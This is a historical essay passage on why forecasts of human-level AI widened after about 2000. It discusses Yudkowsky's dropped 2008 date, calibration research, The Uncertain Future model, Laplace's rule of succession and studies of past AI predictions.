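4. Nobody knows how the required computing power falls as knowledge grows. The brain supplies only one figure, for what evolution used, and evolution worked by methods very different from an engineer's.

Even a perfect forecast of computing power therefore leaves the date open. The hardware argument yields a year only by treating the required power, *R*(*K*(*t*)), as a constant equal to the power of the brain. Yudkowsky thinks that knowledge only grows, so the required power falls while the available power rises, and the available power must eventually be enough. His argument is compatible with near certainty that AI will come.

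He illustrates the difficulty with his joking "Moore's Law of Mad Science," under which the IQ needed to destroy the Earth falls by one point every eighteen months. Even if that rate were exactly right, nobody could work out the year of the disaster without knowing the IQ needed today.

He had used the argument's main premise before, to reach the opposite conclusion. In January 2001 he defended the 2008 date to Fehlinger with a comparison to a slow spreadsheet, and in 2021 he reused that comparison to show that a good designer could get by with less computing than the brain. In both years he believed that the hardware requirement depends on what the builder knows. In 2001 he thought he knew enough to say how far the requirement had fallen, but by 2021 he no longer thought so. He had become less confident about the software, and the events of late 2002 are an obvious place to look for the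 cause.

Yudkowsky's 2021 text states the argument clearly, but it is poor evidence of when he adopted it. He recalls one real exchange, from about 2004, when Kurzweil gave a talk forecasting human-level computing in a thousand-dollar machine by 2023. Yudkowsky remembers asking why computers would keep improving at the same pace after that, once AIs were doing the research. He did not challenge the 2023 date.

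By 2006 his doubts were more general. In the draft chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the field of AI had a reputation for making huge promises and failing to keep them, and that most observers conclude from this that AI is hard. He pointed out that building a star from hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers aren't known for promising to do it. He thought the problem with AI was that people easily come to believe they understand it far better than they do. His own date of 2008, which he had based on a design in his head, is a good example, though he didn't mention it there.

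### Work that people can schedule and ideas that they can't

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of MIRI gave a more general reason why software is hard to forecast. They distinguished "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight, progress that depends on an unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, usually come out late but not absurdly late, even though making one takes much creative work. Moore's law is perhaps the purest example of grind, because the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out to a smooth curve.

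The timing of insights is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they pointed out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a major problem. AI might be even harder to predict, because nobody knows which ideas it is missing, whereas mathematicians knew exactly what they were trying to prove. Forecasters could be more hopeful if any one of several ideas would be enough, but they would need good grounds for thinking so.

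Armstrong and Sotala put Bostrom's 1998 paper in a category they called "Moore's law hence AI". Such an argument works only if its author has shown that no new insight is necessary, and they found that this step was often missing. This criticism is a little harsh on Bostrom, who spent a whole section on software trying to show that little new insight was needed. He argued that the brain probably uses only a few learning rules, that much of the cortex organizes itself, and that researchers were not far from knowing the rules. But he ended with a guess of fifteen years, which he himself called wild, and his whole forecast could be no more certain than that guess.

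They made an exception for whole brain emulation, which Yudkowsky had called uploading. They thought Sandberg and Bostrom had argued convincingly in 2008 that it would take only long, routine work. The hardware argument is much stronger for emulation, because an emulation has to reproduce what the brain does and can't take a shortcut.

The distinction also explains why Yudkowsky dropped his target date along with his old plan. He had exchanged what he saw as an engineering job for a search for ideas. By 2010 his institute described AI itself in similar terms. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) suspected that AI was mainly a software problem.

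The Riemann hypothesis has since been proved. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody in 2012 had a method that would have produced the year 2026, so the hypothesis is still an example of something hard to date. But the proof also blurs the line between grind and insight, because an idea that had escaped mathematicians for 167 years came with the help of a machine that people built partly by adding computing power. This doesn't help date the first such machine, since somebody has to build it before it can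 supply ideas.

### Putting limits on the unknowns

In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky has Moravec reply that not knowing a number exactly is different from knowing nothing about it. Moravec says his estimate of the brain's computing power could hardly be wrong by more than a factor of a thousand. Since computers improve a thousandfold in about ten years, the forecast widens from 2010 to a range of 2000 to 2020, which is still informative.

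Forecasters can also estimate how fast algorithms improve. In a later part of the dialogue, which a wiki page titled *Moore's Law* quotes, the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy answers that its model already includes such a term, with the computing cost of a task halving every two to three years. Suppose that available power doubles every 1.5 years and required power halves every 2.5. The gap between them then closes at a rate of

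1/1.5 + 1/2.5 ≈ 1.07 doublings a year

At this rate, a factor of ten in the requirement moves the date by only about three years. If the estimate of the requirement is too low by ten orders of magnitude, as the minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop suspected, AI comes 31 years later. On these assumptions, AI arrives within a few decades even if the requirement is extremely uncertain.

Yudkowsky answers that the brain's computing power is the wrong quantity to put bounds on. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The comparison is a bit unfair, because computing power limits what a program can do in a way that wattage does not. His stronger objection is that, by the same reasoning, supercomputers should already match the eyesight and agility of spiders, which need far less computing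 than people.

A more serious weakness of the calculation above is that it assumes the requirement falls smoothly. Researchers measure the halving time on tasks that machines can already do. If AI needs an idea that nobody has had, perhaps no realistic amount of computing would be enough today, and the requirement will drop suddenly when the idea comes, which might be next year or in eighty years. Existing computers may also be fast enough, and people may just not know how to program them. A forecaster who takes this seriously should spread probability further in both directions, putting some on the next few years and some on dates a century away. The resulting distribution is wide, but it doesn't imply complete ignorance, because faster computers and better algorithms still make AI more likely in each decade than it would otherwise be.

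The other way to attack the argument is to deny that knowledge and computing power are separate factors, since more computing can stand in for ideas or help people find them. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet made a famous leap in recognizing images. *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* points out that its design and training method would have looked very familiar to a specialist in 1989, and gives much of the credit to the engineers who made chips faster and cheaper and the people who collected the data. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017), an unnamed researcher at a large industry laboratory went further. This person thought the researchers of the mid-1950s would have reached roughly the same point within ten to twenty years if they had had the hardware and data of 2017.

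If that is right, ideas follow hardware after a lag, and the hardware trend is a much better guide than Yudkowsky allows. But this is one person's guess about a history that didn't happen, and it includes a lag of ten to twenty years, which is long enough to move a date from 2008 to the late 2020s.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula from economics to describe how far computing power and research effort can replace each other. If the formula's parameter ρ is below zero, increasing one input while the other stays fixed can raise output only up to a ceiling, which is 32 times the starting output when ρ is −0.2 and the inputs have equal weights. If ρ is above zero, there is no ceiling. In this dispute, a positive ρ would mean that enough computing power could make up for a shortage of ideas, and a negative ρ would mean that no amount could, but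 nobody in 2005 knew which was true of AI.

Writers of the time had misjudged the method that AlexNet's designers used to train it. That method, backpropagation, adjusts the connections in a network to reduce its errors. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and he looked to neuroscience for something better. In a 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky compared the hopes that early researchers had placed in such networks to alchemy. Both men knew of the method and expected it to fall short, so neither could have used the hardware trend to predict when it would succeed. Yudkowsky did describe in the same chapter how AI might come from a gradual build-up of algorithms that happen to work, without anyone understanding the whole, but he raised this as a path to catastrophe and gave no date for it.

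Yudkowsky has since conceded part of the point. He had once argued against Hanson that general designs could do well without much special tinkering for each field, and had meant this as a minimum. In the 2021 dialogue, he admits that, judging by his reaction to systems such as AlphaGo and GPT-3, he must have half forgotten it was only a minimum. He had given up a near date because of doubts about the software, and these systems did better than he expected.

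## How overconfidence research and probability models widened the forecasts

Doubts about software gave Yudkowsky good reason to abandon a near date, but he could have replaced 2008 with, say, 2040 and been just as sure. The case for a wide range came partly from psychologists, who had found that people who give a range for an unknown number usually make it much too narrow. From 2008, members of the Singularity Institute also built simple probability models of when AI might arrive, which tended to give wide ranges even when users felt fairly sure of each input.

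### What psychologists had found about confidence

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky emailed the Extropians and several other lists two chapters for the book that Bostrom was co-editing (*Two draft papers*, 2006). The first was on AI as a global risk, and the second reviewed experiments on common errors of judgement. The second chapter's August draft, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), contains the same evidence on overconfidence as the published version, Yudkowsky (2008).

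In the central experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions, such as how many eggs the United States produces in a year. For each question, people gave a lower bound they were 99% sure was too low and an upper bound they were 99% sure was too high. The two bounds make a 98% range, so about 20 out of 1,000 true values should have fallen outside it, but 426 did.

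Changing the instructions hardly helped. When 35 people gave bounds that they were 99.9% sure of, 40% of the true values still fell outside. Another 35 gave a "minimum" and a "maximum" and missed 47%, and a group that gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values missed 38%. People seem to have given ranges of about the same width whatever level of confidence the experimenters asked for. Training helped more. A new group, which should have missed only 2%, missed 34% at first and 19% after Alpert and Raiffa had scored their answers and explained calibration to them at length.

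Expertise does not reliably prevent overconfidence. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia for 1,531 patients with a cough. Among the patients they rated most likely to have it, at 88% on average, fewer than 20% did. In another, seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it failed, and gave ranges that they thought had a 50% chance of being right. All seven ranges missed. These misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than seven independent ones would be, because the engineers were all predicting the same embankment and could all have missed because it was unusual.

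People are more overconfident when they feel more certain. When experimenters asked which of two causes of death was more common, people who gave odds of up to 3 to 1 were right about as often as those odds implied, but those who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right only 73% of the time. A forecaster who takes this research seriously should therefore move the 10% and 90% years further apart, but has no reason to change the median.

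Correcting for the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, pushes the median forecast later. Roger Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students near the end of a year-long thesis when they realistically expected to hand it in, and when they would hand it in if everything went as badly as possible. On average they took 55 days, 22 days longer than expected and a week longer than their worst case. In a later study, only 45% of students finished by the date they had been 99% sure of. Other researchers found that people's "best guess" and "best case" forecasts were indistinguishable.

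Yudkowsky's early dates fit this pattern well. In January 2001 he expected AI in about 2008, only two years later than the most optimistic date he gave in 1999. The students also had a great advantage over him, because they had finished other coursework and could remember how late it was. But the planning fallacy concerns forecasts of one's own work, so it can't be used to predict how long another team will take to build AI.

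The psychologist Philip Tetlock weakened the case for relying on expert forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on some twenty years of forecasts by 284 specialists in politics and economics. As a group they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than those who explained everything with one big idea. Muehlhauser and Salamon cited Tetlock in 2012 as a reason not to rely on expert opinion about AI. AI forecasters may well do worse than Tetlock's specialists, because they have to look decades ahead without feedback, whereas most of his questions had answers within a few years.

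### Why a detailed story feels likely

A further error concerns the stories behind the dates. If *A* and *B* are two events, the chance that both happen can't be greater than the chance that *A* happens:

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*A*)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this error among professional forecasters. At a congress in the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although adding the invasion could only make the forecast less likely to come true.

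When Yudkowsky presented the fallacy at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) called the example ridiculous, because "plausible" does not mean "probable". That objection is fair for experiments that depend on how people read a question, but the 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's chapter describes one in which students bet for real money. The experimenters rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones twenty times, and a student won $25 if the chosen sequence of colours turned up. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green to the front, so it could not appear unless the shorter one did. Yet 65% of the 125 students bet on the longer sequence, which has a larger share of green and so looks more like what the die would produce.

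The Singularity Institute's hopes for 2008 depended on a conjunction. The institute still needed tax-exempt status, a detailed design, money and engineers, and the design had to work. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of happening on time, the chance of all five was

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

and each further step would have lowered it.

The 2006 draft also points out that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. Suppose there are five independent routes to superhuman intelligence, such as seed AI, uploading and brain implants, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding by 2050. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Someone who understands the conjunction fallacy should therefore trust any one story about 2008 less and be less confident that nothing will happen by 2050.

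### What Yudkowsky did with his own range

Yudkowsky applied the lesson to himself near the end of the chapter. He recalled once believing there was a 90% chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. This now seemed to him "complete gibberish", and he asked where he had got the numbers. He did not say when he had held this view. The range differs from the range of 2005 to 2020 he gave in about 2001, and its peak is ten years later than his date of 2008, so it may come from another time.

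One can estimate from the psychology alone how much wider Yudkowsky's twenty-year range should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, a true 98% range extends about 2.33 standard deviations either side of the middle. Alpert and Raiffa's subjects gave 98% ranges that contained only 57% of the true values, about as many as a range extending 0.80 standard deviations either side would contain. Their ranges were therefore too narrow by a factor of 2.33 ÷ 0.80, or almost three. If Yudkowsky was as overconfident about AI as they were about the quantities they estimated, his range should have been nearly sixty years long. AI had not arrived by 2006, so the extra years had to be added to the end, and a 90% range starting in 2006 would have run to about 2064.

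This estimate is rough, because nobody knows whether people are as overconfident about AI as they are about eggs, and errors in dates probably don't follow a bell curve. But it suggests that the calibration research could explain a range of decades, though not a range of centuries on its own.

The chapter is good evidence that the research influenced him. He presented his old range as an example of the errors he had just described, and said he had made up detailed scenarios without realizing that each detail made them less likely. The chapter is weaker evidence of whether he read the research before he gave up the range. In the 2006 draft, he recalled coming across an overconfidence result by accident, in a casual description online, and finding it so hard to believe that he wrote to the author to ask whether the experiment was real, but he didn't say when this happened. He might have read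 about the research and then given up the range, or he might have lost faith in the range when he gave up his plan in late 2002 and later found an explanation for his mistake.

Yudkowsky also warned that knowing about overconfidence research is dangerous, because people are tempted to use it only against their opponents. The research applies equally to anyone who is sure that AI is centuries away. It can't determine when AI will arrive, which depends on facts about computers and minds. He did not replace the old range with a new one.

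### A tool for combining doubts

Some of his colleagues thought that people should state their uncertainty in full. In the summer of 2008, a group at the Singularity Institute did most of the work on a web application called *The Uncertain Future*. The institute announced its release on 12 December 2009, according to the project's notes. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) had already presented it that July at a conference on computing and philosophy, in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They complained that the best-known futurists each concentrated on a single scenario, and that Kurzweil gave ranges of dates without attaching probabilities to them. They cited research on the conjunction fallacy as a reason to expect that even experts would trust an easily pictured scenario too much.

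The front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* (The Uncertain Future), splits the question of when someone will invent human-level AI into four:

1. Is human-level AI possible in principle?
2. How long will it take if business carries on as usual?
3. What if a nuclear war or other catastrophe interrupts the research?
4. What if ways of enhancing the human brain speed the research up?

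Users of The Uncertain Future answer with probabilities, entering, for example, one distribution for how long Moore's law will last and another for how much computing power it takes to model a brain. Relevant experts' views appear next to each question, so someone who knows nothing about nuclear war can use a specialist's estimate. For most questions, the developers chose a log-normal distribution, a single-humped curve that spreads by multiplication instead of addition and so suits a quantity that might be ten or a thousand times larger than one's best guess. *Uncertain Future Math* lists the outputs, which include the probability of AI made by copying the brain, of AI by any method, and of a major disaster.

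A simplified calculation for a single year, say 2040, shows how the pieces combine. The inputs are invented.

- A user thinks there is a 70% chance that computers will be powerful enough by then to run a copy of a brain, and a 40% chance that people will know enough about brains to make one. Both are necessary, so the chance of AI by this route is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%.
- The user gives a 30% chance to AI that does not copy the brain. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.72 × 0.70, or about 50%.
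- All of this assumes that human-level AI is possible, which the user thinks 95% likely. The chance falls to 47%.
- There is also a 10% chance that a disaster stops the work first, which leaves about 42%.

The user has never had to name a year. Repeating the calculation for 2041, 2042 and so on traces out the whole distribution.

Rayhawk and colleagues reported that for many users, the main scenario turned out to have only a minority of the probability. This follows from multiplication. Suppose someone's picture of the future is that Moore's law lasts until about 2030, that a brain needs between 10^16 and 10^17 operations per second, that no disaster happens, and that nobody learns to enhance human intelligence much. The person gives these four beliefs probabilities of 60%, 50%, 85% and 80%. No single one is less likely than not, but together they come to

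0.60 × 0.50 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.20

The other 80% covers futures that differ in at least one respect. AI could come sooner in some of them, for example if the brain needs less computing power than expected.

The model stops when AI arrives, when a catastrophe happens, or in 2070. It can therefore give, say, a 60% chance that AI arrives by 2070, but it can't give a year in the twenty-second century by which that chance reaches 90%. Yudkowsky had rejected his own range by August 2006, before the tool appeared, so the tool can't have changed his mind about it. It matters to this history because it made a wide distribution the normal result of thinking carefully about when AI would arrive, at an institute that had been publishing target dates eight years earlier.

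### How many years a factor of ten is worth

Much of the width comes from doubt about the brain. If computing power doubles at a steady rate, the doubt about when computers will be fast enough is

years of doubt = doubling time × log₂(highest estimate ÷ lowest estimate)

A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. The results grow quickly:

| Highest estimate ÷ lowest | Doublings | Years of doubt, doubling every 18 months | Years of doubt, doubling every 3 years |
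|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10.0 | 15 | 30 |
| 10^6 | 19.9 | 30 | 60 |
| 10^16 | 53.2 | 80 | 159 |

An uncertainty of six powers of ten is realistic. The investigator behind *New report on how much computational power it takes*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), consulted more than thirty experts. The investigator thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at less than 10%. The last row of the table shows the gap between the lowest and highest published estimates in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, which run from 10^12 to 10^28. AI Impacts did not find some of these estimates credible, so the gap overstates the reasonable doubt.

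In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a study of whole brain emulation. The specialists at their workshop were unsure how much detail an emulation would need. AI Impacts reports that the three levels of detail they thought most plausible required 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second. If ordinary computers kept improving on trend, a million dollars would buy enough computing power in 2042, 2068 or 2087, depending on the level. The trend for supercomputers gave 2019, 2033 and 2044. Someone who didn't know which level or trend to use therefore faced a 68-year range, from 2019 to 2087, even before considering the software.

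The doubling time affects late dates most. In 2008 the fastest supercomputer reached 10^15 operations per second. If that is enough for AI, the hardware was ready in 2008 and the future doubling time makes no difference. If AI needs 10^21, the hardware is ready in 2038 with a doubling time of eighteen months and in 2068 with one of three years. A forecaster who is unsure of both the required speed and the doubling time therefore gets a distribution that stretches much further into the future than a single best guess would suggest. If Moore's law ends before computers are fast enough, some of the probability is not assigned to any date.

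This doubt remains. Anthony asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how much computing power it would take to replicate human mental capability, in *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability*. The middle half of their combined forecast runs from 6.8 × 10^14 to 4.3 × 10^19, nearly five powers of ten. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it would take 24 years to grow from the low end of that range to the high end, and half of the probability lies outside the range.

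### Whether the width is real

One objection to these models is that users can make a forecast as wide as they like by splitting one guess into many, even though they have learned nothing new. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* replies sensibly that if an estimate built from pieces differs wildly from someone's impression of the whole, at least one of them is wrong. The person may have combined the pieces badly in their head, in which case the tool helps. But their overall impression may also contain information that the pieces leave out, and then it isn't obvious which estimate to trust.

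Adding factors to a model doesn't always widen its forecast. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 random scenarios in which emulation arrives only once three things are ready: affordable hardware, a way to scan a brain, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. Early dates are rare because all three have to be ready early, and only 2.4% of the arrivals came before 2040. The median was 2064, and the middle half ran from 2053 to 2080, a span of only 27 years. Each extra requirement in a model of this kind pushes the forecast later and may even narrow it.

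Sandberg's paper also shows how much the inputs matter. The dates above count only the scenarios in which emulation arrives, and in 20% of the scenarios computers never become powerful enough. When Sandberg repeated the exercise with a different set of historical data on computer prices and speeds, the median moved only from 2064 to 2059, but the share of scenarios without emulation rose to 51%. With those data, the overall probability of emulation stays below 50% however far ahead one looks. Sandberg told readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since they were in many ways just a combination of his own guesses.

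Errors that affect several inputs at once are harder to deal with. The Uncertain Future treats each of a user's doubts as independent, and its developers list this among the major inaccuracies. Suppose that two delays add up, one with a standard deviation of 15 years and the other of 20. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of

√(15² + 20²) = 25 years

If both delays depend entirely on the same thing, such as the general pace of science, the uncertainty in their total is 15 + 20 = 35 years. A user who is too optimistic about every technology makes the same mistake on every page of the questionnaire, but the model treats these as separate mistakes that partly cancel out. The developers gave the example of brain copying, which needs more computing power and more detailed scanning if the copy has to include every neuron, and less of both if a coarse copy is enough. They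 concluded that the model gives too little probability to very early AI and to long stagnation. The tool's distributions, though wide, were therefore probably still too narrow in this respect.

The other faults the developers listed concern users. Users tend to be overconfident, and the developers advised them to "just widen your distributions". They warned that anyone who starts from the default settings will probably adjust them too little. They also asked users not to skew their answers out of caution, because caution belongs in decisions about what to do. Yudkowsky had mixed forecasting with planning in 2001, when he gave the question of how soon he would have to act as one reason for his new date.

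A more basic objection is that these numbers aren't really probabilities. In the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, one participant called The Uncertain Future the most reasonable public tool for getting a "coherent opinion" about AI out of someone, though mostly a conceptual demonstration. Another, criticizing arguments for donating to the institute and some of Bostrom's philosophy, objected to people calling their vague feelings probabilities and building precise-looking results on shaky assumptions. The developers answered this kind of objection by arguing that people can hardly avoid having probabilities, even if they refuse to state them. Someone who watches for cars when crossing a road, but not for falling anvils, has already judged cars more likely without any statistics on anvils.

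The developers are right that people who must decide what to work on can't avoid such judgements. But the critic has a point, because a result such as 42% looks more exact than any of the guesses behind it. A wide distribution is at least less misleading in this way than a single year.

### Fifty-six years without AI

In their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Salamon, who had helped to build The Uncertain Future, and Muehlhauser described a model that requires almost none of the opinions about brains, chips and wars that The Uncertain Future does. They also warned against being 90% confident either that AI would arrive this century or that it wouldn't.

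They imagined that each year a coin toss decides whether AI arrives, and that nobody knows how the coin is weighted. Researchers had founded the field of AI at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2012 the coin had come up "no AI" 56 times. If the chance of AI in any one year is *p*, the chance of seeing this record is (1 − *p*)⁵⁶:

| Chance of AI each year | Chance of 56 years without AI |
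|---|---|
| 90% | 10^−56 |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 99.4% |

The record almost rules out a 10% chance of AI each year. But it barely distinguishes the last two rows, where the average waits are a hundred years and ten thousand years. Past failure is therefore good evidence against extreme optimism, but it gives very little indication of how late AI might arrive.

To get dates, one has to say how likely each weighting was before the tosses began. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* years without AI, the chance of *m* more years without it is then

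∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ d*p* ÷ ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

This is a form of the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. With *n* = 56, the chance of no AI falls to 90% after about six years, to 50% after 57 and to 10% after 513. The model therefore gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2018, a 50% chance by 2069 and a 90% chance by about 2525.

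The result is a range of five centuries with a median within the lifetime of many people alive in 2012. Tossing the coin every month instead of every year hardly changes it, since the median wait is then 673 months, or 56 years. Other choices change it enormously:

| Start of count | Chance of AI in the first year | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 2018 | 2069 | 2525 |
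| 2008 | 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 2013 | 2017 | 2057 |
| 1956 | 1 in 300 | 2051 | 2367 | 5207 |

Someone could defend starting the count in 2008 by arguing that AI had no real chance until computers were about as fast as a brain, so earlier failures are uninformative. This choice moves the median from 2069 to 2017. With a uniform prior, the median wait is always about as long as the time already counted, so the starting year largely determines the forecast.

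The uniform prior is also hard to believe. It implies that in 1956 there was an even chance of human-level AI within a year, which even the optimists at Dartmouth did not expect. Tom Davidson made this criticism in a 2021 Open Philanthropy report on forecasts that use very little information, and preferred a first-year chance of around 1 in 300, based on comparisons with other ambitious research goals. That figure moves the median in the simple yearly model by three centuries, as the last row of the table shows. Davidson also tried counting researchers or computing power instead of calendar years. Both had been growing fast, so a year in the 2010s counted for much more than one in the 1960s, which made AI more likely in the near future.

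Muehlhauser and Salamon said that their model simplified a great deal and that a different starting point would give a different result. They offered it only as a first estimate for people to revise in light of other evidence. Used this way, it is a good check on a narrow forecast. Anyone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive within a given twenty years needs evidence strong enough to narrow a very wide initial estimate. In 2001, Yudkowsky's evidence was a design he had not yet written down.

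The same two-hundred-year-old rule would have given a wide range in 2001. After 45 years of failure to build AI, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates would have been about 2006, 2047 and 2415, a range of about four centuries. The rule would also have given AI a 13% chance of arriving by the end of 2008. The next eleven years without AI moved the median 22 years later, but the range was already wide before then.

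## What past predictions and expert polls showed

The rule of succession uses only the fact that AI had not arrived. By 2012 forecasters could also look at sixty years of published predictions and a handful of polls. The Singularity Institute and FHI gathered much of this evidence between 2011 and 2013. Yudkowsky had rejected his old range by 2006, so this evidence can't explain why he gave up his near dates, but both institutes had it when they published wide ranges.

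### Ninety-five dated predictions

The Singularity Institute paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong posted the first results in *AI timeline predictions* on LessWrong in August 2012, then analysed them with Sotala in the paper that distinguished grind from insight.

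To compare the predictions, Armstrong turned each one into a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded it down.
- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a collection of expert opinions, he took the median expert's date.
- If the predictor dated only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgement, because they can describe either a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could differ by fifty years under these rules, although the people making them probably mean much the same thing.

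The same rules reduce Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 to the single year 2017, and Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 to 2012. The data can therefore show whether people's central dates moved but not whether their ranges widened, and the change in ranges is half of what needs explaining about the years from 2000 to 2014.

The predicted dates for AI varied widely. Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven predictions fell after 2100. Armstrong admitted in *AI timeline prediction data* that one of the seven was his own. He had predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, but he no longer stood by that date when he released the spreadsheet. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, left out the predictions beyond 2100 and still got a standard deviation of 26 years. Some of that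 spread may come from people making their predictions in different years. Two people who said "in twenty years", one in 1960 and the other in 2010, would agree about the wait but give dates fifty years apart.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at how far ahead each prediction placed AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed, most of them made before the slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s, showed much the same pattern. One popular explanation is that a date twenty years away is near enough to make a predictor's work seem relevant, but too far off to be proved wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala thought that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones, and saw strong grounds for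 "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any dated prediction of AI.

The twenty-year pattern is weaker evidence against AI forecasts than it sounds. A forecaster who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived will always give a median wait of twenty years, and could repeat that forecast in 1970 and 2010 without making a mistake. The comparison with failed predictions is also limited, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. The fifteen failures therefore could not include anyone who had looked far ahead in recent decades. The same prediction can also be wrong at one time and right at another, as "twenty years" would be in 1980 and 2020 if AI arrives in 2040. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, counted both the twenty-year habit and the likeness to past failures among the weaker reasons for distrusting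 forecasts of AI.

### What experts need in order to predict well

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect bad predictions. The psychologist James Shanteau had compared the tasks at which experts do well and badly, and found that the task matters more than the expert. In plain words, his list runs as follows:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
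| what they are judging stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| the problem is fairly predictable | it is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get none |
| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective impressions |
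| they can break the problem into parts | they can't |
| aids to decision-making are common | such aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala thought people who predict when AI will arrive have only one condition clearly in their favour: everybody expects and accepts errors. They put most weight on feedback. Experts improve when they find out quickly whether a guess was right, and do much worse when the answer comes late or never. A weather forecaster gets hundreds of results a year, while someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2010 waited twenty years for one result, and then learned only that the date was too early, not by how much.

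A forecaster can make the task easier by splitting the question into parts, as The Uncertain Future did, or by making interim predictions that can be checked sooner. Experts also often do better if they write down their criteria and use a simple model to produce the answer. Armstrong and Sotala found that surprisingly few of the predictors had tried any of these methods, and some openly relied on their feelings.

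This argument doesn't depend on the 95 predictions, so mistakes in that data don't affect it. But *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, notes that the list doesn't show how much harder AI is to predict than other things, or how accurate to expect the predictions to be. A reader who accepts the list should widen a forecast, but needs another source to decide by how much.

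### Do people predict AI just before they die?

Many people suspected a more personal bias. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that colleagues who hoped to live on by copying their minds into computers expected the technology to arrive shortly before they were likely to die. In a 1993 talk, she plotted their predictions against the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the years matched for everyone. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

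Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, stated the idea as a law in 2007, in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. He named it partly after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope. The law holds that most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. With a researcher's help, Kelly charted the Singularity predictions he could find against the predictors' birth dates. Even assuming a lifespan of 100 years, the predictor would live to see the Singularity in only half of the cases, fewer than his law claims.

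Armstrong and Sotala tested the narrower claim that people predict AI will arrive at the very end of their lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is good evidence against Maes's pattern as a general rule. It does not refute Kelly's law, because a thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits that law but not Maes's pattern.

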